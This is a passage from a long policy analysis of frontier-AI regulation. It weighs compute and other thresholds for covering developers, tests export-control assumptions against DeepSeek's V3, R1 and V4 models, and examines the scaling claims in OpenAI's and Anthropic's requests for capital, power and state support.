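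Some of the criticism also bears on how long the bill's definition of a covered developer would stay current. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called officials' rulemaking power under the bill "almost nonexistent". If that extends to the definition, only Congress could update a compute threshold that Anthropic itself expects to go out of date.

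### Users, rankings and borrowed outputs

Counting users is a reasonable way to find models whose failures would affect many people. It is much less useful for catastrophic risk, since a model that nobody outside its developer has used could still break into another company. Regulators can also count users only after release, when a dangerous model may already have done harm.

Officials could instead compare each model with the best one available. The EU AI Act does this when it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A numerical version could cover every model within 15 points of the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about a year's progress at the recent rate. Anyone can run public benchmarks on a released model, so officials could easily use this rule to find strong models from unknown developers.

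But a model can drop off the list without becoming any safer. GPT-5 had the top score in August 2025. Thirteen months later it was no less capable, but it fell outside the range because it was 17 points behind GPT-6 Astra. A relative score is therefore better for choosing which new models to test than for deciding when to lift a safeguard.

A law could also cover developers that distil a regulated model by training on its outputs. These developers know before training that they plan to distil the model, and its owner may notice unusually heavy use. Anthropic's framework would create channels for companies to report such copying to the government and to each other. But developers can hide it by using many accounts or buying the outputs from someone else. The rule would also need to set a minimum amount of outputs used in training, because AI-written text is common online and almost any new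 model will be trained on some of it.

### Three developers

Suppose a large lab, a start-up and a university each finish a model this year. The lab's and the start-up's models can carry out serious cyberattacks. The university's model is much larger but can't.

| | Large lab | Start-up | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Annual AI revenue | $4 billion | $20 million | None |
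| Annual AI research spending | $3 billion | $80 million | $60 million |
| Points behind the best model | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| Business users in the EU | 200,000 | 3,000 | None |
| Trained on a regulated model's outputs | No | Yes | No |

If the developers cooperate and the tests work as intended, they catch the following:

| Test | Large lab | Start-up | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | No | No | Yes |
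| More than 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No |
| Cyber capability test | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's mixed test | No | No | No |
| At least 10,000 business users in the EU | Yes | No | No |
| Within 15 points of the best model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trained on a regulated model's outputs | No | Yes | No |

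Anthropic's test would not cover the lab, whose model took too little compute, the university, which is too small, or the start-up, which meets neither condition. The lab would qualify if it trained one other model with more than 10^25 FLOP, as today's leading labs probably all do. But it would fall outside the test if efficient methods let it keep every model below that threshold. If meeting either condition were enough, the test would cover the lab, but it would also cover the university's harmless model and still miss the start-up.

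Lawmakers could better identify which developers to regulate by applying a spending test and a capability test separately. The lab would have security duties before training because of its research budget. Officials would run public benchmarks on other developers' models and give the dangerous-capability test only to the models that score near the top. This would identify the start-up and clear the university at little cost.

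The start-up would still have no duties until it had finished its model. If it published the weights before officials ran their tests, anyone could keep a copy, and designating the model later wouldn't remove those copies. A rule on borrowed outputs would bring this start-up to officials' attention earlier, but only if it admitted using them. Another start-up could reach the same ability with its own efficient method, and none of these tests would identify it before training.

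## Testing compute-centred policy against the DeepSeek episode

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering and performed nearly as well as the best American systems. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and some commentators concluded from R1's performance that the policy had failed. An event like this can test a policy if analysts first write down what the policy predicted, then establish what happened, and only then ask which assumption failed.

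### Predictions made before the event

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had already worked out what cheaper training should do. They wrote a model's performance as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where *i* is the money spent on training compute, *f_h* converts money into operations, and *f_a* converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. Small developers can therefore reach a given level of performance for less money, while large developers get better performance from the same budget. Pilz and colleagues expected the biggest spenders to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and others to follow as costs fell.

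They didn't say how long the others would take, so even a short delay would be consistent with their model. A stricter test needs to state what would count against each assumption:

| Assumption | Prediction for a company with restricted access to chips | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limits who leads | It won't build the best model | It takes the lead and keeps it |
| Compute limits who can follow | It falls further and further behind | It matches the leaders within months, and the gap doesn't grow |
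| Compute marks which models are dangerous | Its models below a legal threshold are weaker than those above | A model below the threshold does as well as models above it |

Export controls depend on the assumptions about leading and following, and compute thresholds on the one about danger.

### What DeepSeek reported

R1 was built on V3, a general model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore

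$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

or a third of the European Union's threshold. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) give the time each stage took on Nvidia's H800 chips, and price it at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
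| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an earlier version whose outputs helped train R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1, preparation of training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The cost comes to $5.576 million for V3 and another $294,000 for R1. CTV News reported that DeepSeek first published R1's cost in September 2025, in a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. News reports have often given V3's cost as R1's, and Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* still did so in 2026.

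V3's published training cost covers only the official training run. DeepSeek states that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of an R1-type model, and the published costs don't list that model's training separately. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, roughly 180 times the cost of V3's run.

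The reported numbers are at least consistent with each other. Dividing V3's compute by its pre-training time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, a little below the 400 trillion that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.5 million chip-hours from general formulas, close to the 2.8 million reported. Outsiders can check the model's size but not the number of training tokens, so DeepSeek could have understated both the tokens and the hours.

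### How people explained it at the time

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, reducing the company's market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors seem to have feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, although V3's cost had been public for a month. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* called the fall baffling, arguing that AI companies use any savings to train better models. Nvidia was worth over $5 trillion by April 2026, which supports him. But Nvidia's share price depends on worldwide demand for chips, so the fall was poor evidence about whether export controls were holding China back.

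*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cited V3 as evidence that export controls can't completely stop a country from developing near-frontier models. Others thought the controls had backfired, and Fortune (2026) suggested that Chinese developers had become efficient because chips were scarce. DeepSeek's use of the H800 gives this some support. Nvidia designed the chip to comply with the 2022 rules, so it calculates as fast as the banned H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers got around much of the delay by having the chips calculate while data was in transit. But companies with plenty of chips also save money by using them efficiently, so it is hard to know how much of DeepSeek's work was a response to the controls.

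Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argued in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that the export controls had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the restrictions, and the H800 remained legal until October 2023. If officials had banned the H800 sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which has 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. Lin and Heim also pointed out that if scarcity led to better ideas, start-ups with little compute would be leading the field.

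In 2024, before V3 came out, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His remark therefore wasn't a response to the controversy, and it suggests that the controls were already hindering DeepSeek, even if they hadn't stopped it.

Amodei thought V3 continued an existing trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3's lower quality than the best American models accounted for a further factor of two. On those estimates, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. Eight times V3's reported cost is about $45 million, and Amodei said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions. He didn't give an exact figure, and he was defending export controls that would hold back a competitor.

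Public estimates of compute give a mixed answer. RAND put the long-run trend at a halving of the compute needed every eight months. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and came out 21 months before V3, so by V3's release the trend implied

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{2^{21/8}} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

for a model of the same quality. V3 used almost exactly that much and was probably somewhat better than GPT-4. Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, though, V3 was far ahead of the trend. The two models did about equally well on MMLU, but V3 took less than a tenth of the compute and came out only five months later. The trend would have cut the compute by about a third. Part of the difference is that Meta chose a design that uses every parameter on every token.

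Even if Amodei is right, his explanation helps forecasters more than lawmakers. Forecasters who had already allowed for the trend he describes had no reason to change their predicted dates because of V3. But the same trend lets developers train increasingly capable models while staying below any fixed compute threshold.

### V4 and the chips behind it

If Lin and Heim were right that the controls needed time, DeepSeek should have fallen further behind as its older chips became outdated. The company released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that the larger version, V4-Pro, was 3 to 6 months behind the best models in reasoning. Amodei had estimated that V3 was 7 to 10 months behind. The gap doesn't seem to have grown, but neither estimate is neutral, since Amodei runs a rival company and DeepSeek was judging its own product. On DeepSeek's internal tests of longer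 tasks, V4-Pro only approached the level of Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

DeepSeek increased its training compute slowly. It trained V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly three times as much as V3. Heim and Koessler reported that compute for the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, which would have produced a sixfold increase over the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro. The slower growth is consistent with a shortage of chips, though DeepSeek may also have preferred a model that was cheap to run.

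It is less clear which chips trained V4. Huawei said its chips did some of the training, according to *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (The Straits Times). In June, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported that a Huawei-led team, not DeepSeek, had used about 1,000 Huawei chips to post-train V4-Pro. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chips worked well for running models but that their makers were still struggling with training.

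There is also some evidence that DeepSeek used banned American chips. Will DePue published it in November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' forensic study, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Developers start training from random values, and the finished weights retain traces of them. DePue recovered these traces and looked for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had released since April matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while the companies' earlier models matched an older generation. He confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips for V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4.

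DePue says his method identifies the chips that created the weights, and that this supports but doesn't prove the claim that Blackwell chips were also used for training. The traces also don't show whether the chips were in China or rented in another country. This is a single study, but anyone can repeat it because the weights are public.

Meanwhile, the American government loosened some of its export rules. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have limited chip exports to most of the world, partly to stop smuggling and Chinese data centres abroad. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. In January 2026 the administration approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. By April, disagreements in both countries over the terms had held up shipments, according to The Straits Times.

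We therefore still don't know what strict, lasting controls would have done. That makes the controls too easy to defend, because a supporter can blame any Chinese success on a loophole. Supporters could instead say in advance what would change their minds. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes a possible test. If chips matter as much as Lin and Heim believe, a model trained entirely on Huawei chips should arrive late or be clearly worse than its American rivals.

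### Does compute limit who leads?

This assumption held up. V3 and V4 came close to the best American models, but DeepSeek itself said that V4-Pro trailed them. DeepSeek also had a lot of compute. Amodei guessed that the major American AI companies had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek's reported 50,000. Many start-ups could have afforded V3's final training run, but the episode doesn't show that a small start-up could have done the same as DeepSeek.

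The DeepSeek episode is only one case, and American companies also had more money, larger research teams and more customers. We can't tell from it alone how much of their lead came from compute.

The leaders have also not pulled away as Amodei expected. He thought several companies could produce good reasoning models only because the method was new, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as training runs grew. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek described V4-Pro as on a par with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, models from two other Chinese developers, and only slightly worse than the best closed models on public tests of longer tasks. Companies may still need large amounts of compute to lead, but it may not be enough to keep rivals far behind.

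### Does compute limit who can follow?

Compute-centred policy delays followers, but it delayed DeepSeek by months rather than years. Such a policy could still be worthwhile if it aims only to gain time. RAND describes export controls this way, as constraints that add up over time rather than absolute barriers. But the delay is too short to support a plan that depends on permanently keeping a capability from other countries.

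Followers can also catch up with little training compute, most simply by downloading a model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and by September 2025 people had downloaded its R1 model from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Pilz and colleagues had warned that publishing weights lets others skip the cost of training, and that nobody can reverse the release.

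Distillation is another. DeepSeek used it on its own models, fine-tuning six smaller open ones on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems worked through by its larger models. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, and each small model went through them two or three times. With three passes, a 32-billion-parameter model needs

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.3 \times 10^{10}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

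which is less than a thousandth of the compute used for V3. Someone still has to train the small model's original version and the large model that supplies the examples.

American companies and officials have accused DeepSeek of using their technology improperly. The day before V4's release, the White House accused China of stealing the intellectual property of American AI labs on an industrial scale. DeepSeek has said that it didn't intentionally use synthetic data generated by OpenAI, which doesn't rule out training on text from OpenAI's models that had spread across the web. If DeepSeek did rely on American models, its published compute figures understate what its abilities required, because part of the work was done on American labs' chips. That would strengthen the case that compute limits who leads but weaken the case for controlling followers through chips, since chip controls don't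 stop anyone from collecting a model's answers.

Chip controls seem to have affected DeepSeek's service to customers more than its research. The South China Morning Post reported that V4 would have limited capacity until new Huawei systems shipped in the second half of 2026. DeepSeek initially charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. V4-Pro has only about four times as many active parameters, so running costs don't fully explain the price difference. But DeepSeek made a 75 per cent price cut permanent within about a month, before the Huawei systems were due. The original price may therefore have reflected a sales strategy as well as a shortage. Shan and Patel (2026) still wrote in October, in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, that the company "cannot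 buy the compute it needs".

Limiting how many copies of a model a country can run still matters for safety and security. Someone planning a single cyberattack may need only a few copies, but a company trying to automate its AI research would need thousands. The assumption about followers should therefore distinguish between matching a model and running it at scale. Chip controls have done little to stop followers from matching models, though they may have limited how many copies followers can run.

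### Does compute mark which models are dangerous?

The DeepSeek episode most weakened the assumption that a model's training compute indicates its capability. V3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, but training it took a third of the EU's compute threshold, while training Llama took almost four times that threshold. A European regulator relying on compute alone would have presumed that Llama posed systemic risk and ignored V3.

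That doesn't show that V3 was dangerous. Neither model is known to have caused a catastrophe, and neither may have needed close scrutiny. But if regulators had good reason to examine one, much the same reason applied to the other.

Training compute is still informative about capability when a developer uses the same methods for two models. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of V4-Pro's total. In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Pro scored higher on knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks. V4-Flash came close on reasoning problems when it was allowed more reasoning. DeepSeek rated it about equal on these problems to GPT-5.2, a leading American model from the previous December, even though V4-Flash used less training compute than V3.

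Officials can therefore use training compute to help choose which of a company's models to test first. It is much less reliable for comparing models from different years or developers, but a fixed legal threshold relies on such comparisons.

V4-Pro also shows that a model's classification can depend on which training compute regulators count. Its pre-training compute is only 3 per cent below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. R1 took about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as V3. If V4-Pro's later training took the same share, its total would be about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

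## Reading scaling claims in developers' bids for capital, energy and state support

AI companies often rely on the scaling hypothesis when they ask investors for money or governments for power, land and credit. They know more than outsiders about how well scaling works, but they also gain if people believe in it. Five questions help in reading such a claim:

1. What is the company asking for, and from whom?
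2. What must be true about scaling for the request to make sense?
3. What evidence does the company offer?
4. Who gains if the audience agrees, and who pays if the claim is wrong?
5. What result would show that the claim was false, and by when?

The second question needs the most care, because a company may be claiming that larger training runs produce better models, that better models earn more than they cost, or that customers will need ever more chips to run the models. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

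### OpenAI's for-profit arm

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. It explained in the announcement that it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

OpenAI had little public evidence for its claim, since Kaplan and colleagues didn't publish their scaling laws until 2020. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) had shown that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months, but it didn't measure how much developers gained from the increase. The company also had its own experimental results, which outsiders couldn't fully check.

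Investors and employees stood to profit if the claim was right. But a poorly funded rival could have disproved it by matching OpenAI's models, and none did for years. The claim was also unfashionable. A year later, Branwen still described OpenAI as nearly alone in betting on scale, so OpenAI probably wasn't just telling investors what they wanted to hear.

### What each step costs in "Three Observations"

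Sam Altman made the financial argument more explicit in his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If R is those resources and k is a constant, then

$$I = k \log_{10} R$$

Each equal step in intelligence therefore multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. If each step takes ten times the resources of the one before and the first costs $1 billion, the next costs $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion.

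On its own, this is a reason to stop investing at some point. Altman's case for continuing rests on another of his observations, that the social and economic value of each step grows faster than exponentially. Suppose the first step is worth $2 billion:

| Step | Cost | Value if it triples each time | Value if it grows tenfold each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
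| 2 | $10 billion | $6 billion | $20 billion |
| 3 | $100 billion | $18 billion | $200 billion |

Value grows exponentially in both columns, but the investment keeps paying off only if value grows at least as fast as cost. No scaling law gives the growth rate of value, so an investor could lose money on the second step even if everything Altman wrote about intelligence is correct.

Cheaper computing and better methods make the steps easier to afford. Altman said the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, but the cost of training has probably fallen more slowly. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and chip prices follow the trend Cotra assumed, a fixed budget buys about four times as much effective compute each year, enough for a tenfold step after about 20 months.

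The logarithmic claim is also hard to disprove because intelligence has no agreed unit. Almost any steady improvement fits a logarithm if one chooses the scale afterwards. To test the claim, a company would have to name a measure in advance, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and predict what its model would score at a given level of spending.

### Stargate and the requests for power

Three weeks before publishing his essay, Altman had joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a venture by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The partners said they would invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help them get electricity. The announcement included promises of jobs and American leadership in AI, but no forecast of what models the data centres would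 produce.

Elon Musk, who owned a rival company, replied that Stargate's partners didn't have the money. His objection was about financing, which is a separate question from whether scaling works. Lenders could refuse to finance Stargate even if larger models kept improving, or the partners could build every site and then find the models disappointing. By September 2025 the partners had announced sites for nearly 7 of the planned 10 gigawatts of capacity. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 gigawatt.

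Anthropic made a more testable claim in *Build AI in America* (July 2025), estimating that training a single frontier model would require 5 GW by 2028 and that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW in total. The company asked the government to open federal land, speed up permits and power-line approvals, and support domestic production of grid equipment.

We can convert the 5 GW into training compute. Nvidia's H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment, so 5 GW could supply around 3.6 million of them. At the 400 trillion useful operations per second that Meta achieved, a run of 100 days would use

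$$(3.6 \times 10^6) \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (8.64 \times 10^6) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{28} \text{ FLOP}$$

and newer chips would do more. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Sam McCandlish. To reach 1.2 × 10^28 by 2028, a model near that level would have to grow more than a hundredfold in two years, compared with 16-fold at the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler reported. The company's largest model may be well above the others, and 2028 hasn't arrived, so the estimate could still prove right. But so far the evidence is against it.

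In October 2025, OpenAI wrote to the White House urging the United States to build 100 GW of new generating capacity every year, about twice what it had added in 2024, and pointed to China's faster construction. At Stargate's planned cost of about $50 billion per GW, using all of that capacity for AI data centres would cost $5 trillion a year, or around a sixth of American output. No AI company was planning anything close to this. The target makes more sense as a general energy policy, which would also help factories and households, than as an estimate of what scaling requires.

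The letter also included OpenAI's own forecast that the first $1 trillion spent on AI infrastructure could add more than 5 per cent to economic growth over three years. Officials who wanted to rely on this figure would need to know how much of the growth came from construction, which would occur whether or not the models improved.

### The dispute over a loan guarantee

In the same letter, OpenAI asked for a manufacturing tax credit to cover AI data centres, and for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand industrial production. The request for guarantees attracted wide attention only on 5 November, when Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the government might "backstop" the financing of chips. She soon said she had chosen the wrong word and that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop for its own spending.

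David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other companies would replace any that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that it had discussed them only for chip factories. This is consistent with the letter, which requested guarantees for manufacturing. But a tax credit for data centres would also have moved some of their cost to taxpayers.

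A guarantee makes borrowing cheaper because the government repays the lender if the borrower can't. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's junior debt was trading at a yield of around 8.5 per cent. If a guarantee reduced such a rate to 5 per cent, a company borrowing $100 billion would save $3.5 billion a year. The guarantee would be worth little if lenders already expected to be repaid, so a request for one is evidence that lenders have doubts, though the company may not share them.

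Altman also said that OpenAI expected to end 2025 with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, nearly nine times that revenue. Larger training runs alone couldn't justify them. OpenAI also needed customers to buy far more of what its models produced.

### What governments granted

Federal support mostly took the form of faster reviews and access to land. Shortly before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites that AI companies could lease. Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with Executive Order 14318, which covers data-centre projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million. He told agencies to shorten environmental reviews and make federal land available. The Energy Department chose four of its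 own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

In his order, Trump also told the Commerce Department to offer qualifying projects financial support, which could include loans and loan guarantees. Sacks's promise of no bailout therefore didn't rule out public credit. Two weeks after that promise, the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's electricity, so it could benefit from the cheap public credit without borrowing anything itself.

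Federal permits don't guarantee a connection to the grid. In June 2025 Texas, where Stargate built its first site, passed a law requiring new customers that use at least 75 megawatts to disclose whether they have made similar connection requests elsewhere in the state. Duplicate requests commonly inflate claims about energy demand. If a developer applies to connect the same project in three places, a planner who adds up the applications will count three times the real demand. The law also lets the grid operator cut these customers' supply in an emergency. In 2026 Texas paused data-centre connections.

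Anthropic listed public opposition as a business risk, warning investors that changing attitudes to data centres could affect its access to electricity and water, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company hoped to raise roughly $100 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It was asking for much more than OpenAI did in 2019, and under stricter rules.

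Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a false or misleading statement of material fact in its filing for a first sale of shares, without proving intent to deceive. The legal protection that listed companies have for many forecasts doesn't apply to such a sale. But the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although a company can mislead investors by omitting facts about the opinion's basis. A prediction about scaling is usually an opinion, so investors have a stronger case if the company didn't believe it than if it only proved wrong. No regulator checks such a prediction in advance, and a notice on the filing's cover warns that none has confirmed the filing's accuracy.

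Anthropic's main prediction is that powerful AI will be widely available within a few years. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that the company defines this as AI that matches or exceeds leading human experts in most professional and scientific fields. Anthropic also says that growing use of its Claude models helps to improve them and to pay for further research, and that both processes reinforce themselves. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic's prediction depends on better methods as well as more compute.

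The risk factors that bear most directly on scaling are these:

- Anthropic's safety precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports.
- The differences between advanced models may narrow.
- Most revenue depends on how much customers use the models, while many infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave the company short of cash or in default.
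- New models may develop too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

None of these is a direct warning that larger training runs might stop producing better models. The third would cover the financial consequences if that happened. The fourth is instead about progress that is too fast.

Risk factors are weak evidence of what a company expects, because investors can sue over a risk it left out but have little to gain by suing over a listed one that never materialised. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, pointed out that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The accounts and contracts are more informative because they show what the company has already spent or owes.

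Since late 2025, Anthropic had committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, regardless of how its business performed. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion, and Yeni Şafak likewise reports that the total could nearly double with planned or cancellable contracts. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that an earlier draft put planned spending on data centres and chips at $518 billion. Such totals are comparable only if they include the same kinds of spending.

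Yeni Şafak calls $417 billion nearly 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of early 2026. Revenue then rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which cuts that to just over six years. Huxiu reports that the payments run over eight to ten years, so they would average $42 billion to $52 billion a year, or 62 to 78 per cent of annualised third-quarter revenue. Anthropic could pay that if its sales held up, but it would have less left for everything else.

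The payments won't be even, however. In one set of agreements, Anthropic promised SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, up to $120.5 billion by 2029. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports, quoting the filing, that the cost will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December. That alone equals 55 per cent of third-quarter revenue.

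### Belief and self-interest

One explanation for these claims is that the companies believe them and have mostly been right. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws before he founded Anthropic, so he didn't adopt the idea to sell its shares. He described himself as "one of the most bullish about AI capabilities improving very fast" in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), more than a year before the listing.

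Altman's argument requires value to grow faster than cost, and Anthropic's accounts show this happening with revenue, at least over one year. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was about 14 times higher than a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was 3.8 times higher. That spending fell from 160 per cent of revenue in 2025 to 55 per cent, based on the amounts Huxiu reports (Huxiu's own summary gives 48 per cent).

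The other explanation is that companies exaggerate how much compute they need in order to raise money and discourage competitors. A start-up that believes it needs $500 billion to compete may never try. If companies meant to discourage competitors, they failed with the richest ones. Google, for example, planned to raise $80 billion for its expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). But Google's plan doesn't show how many smaller companies gave up.

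Binding contracts help to distinguish belief from exaggeration, because a company that exaggerates in a contract has to pay for it. Anthropic's commitments are therefore better evidence of belief than Stargate's round number was when it was announced. They are weaker evidence than their size suggests, though, because others share the risk. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so some of their investment can return to them as sales. If the forecasts fail, new shareholders will lose money too, while the founders will have kept control through a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters.

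How a company uses its chips is more revealing. At the rental price used earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, enough for more than 50 such runs. McCandlish argued that training runs are smaller than people assume, but that research and serving customers still take a lot of compute. Epoch AI similarly estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with around $2 billion going to running models for users and most of the rest to research and experiments rather than the final training of released models.

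This undermines any request that a company justifies by the size of its next model, including Anthropic's 5 GW estimate. It is less of a problem for requests based on customer demand, which Anthropic can support with sales, or for Altman's formula, which counts the resources used to run models as well as to train them. It also changes what would disprove the claims. Larger training runs could stop helping while customers kept the data centres busy, or models could keep improving while cheap competitors took the profit. Yeni Şafak reports that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, and that over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

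Critics compare what Anthropic publishes with what it does. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised Amodei's November essay on AI legislation but said people should judge the company by its actions, noting that the only federal bill it had promoted was much weaker (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another critic, Nathan Calvin, lists the company's compute deals, in-house chip team and heavy internal spending on AI research as reasons to doubt its commitment to safety. The same list is good evidence that Anthropic believes compute will make its AI better, since the company is using compute for its own research when it could have sold that compute to customers.

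A developer can sincerely believe in scaling and still request the wrong amount. Before approving a power line or a loan, officials could ask the developer to divide its expected compute between final training runs, research and customers, and to report the actual figures each year. Dean and Larsen proposed similar accounts for checking a slowdown. If customers account for most of the demand, officials can compare the forecast with signed contracts. If research accounts for most of it, they should ask what the company will do with the power if the research isn't profitable.

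## Judging whether spreading belief in scaling sped up AI races

When a company persuades investors that larger models will be better, its competitors hear the argument too. Some people who worry about AI risk therefore think that publishing and promoting the scaling hypothesis did harm by encouraging companies and governments to race. To support that claim, one has to show that:

- a company or government acted sooner, or on a larger scale, than it otherwise would have
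- it did so because someone had explained or promoted scaling, and not just because it had seen GPT-3 or ChatGPT
- nobody else would soon have persuaded it of the same thing.

Faster development is also different from racing, because a lab can train a larger model sooner without taking less care. Safety researchers worry most about races in which competitors give up precautions to get ahead.

### How knowing a rival's position changes the risk

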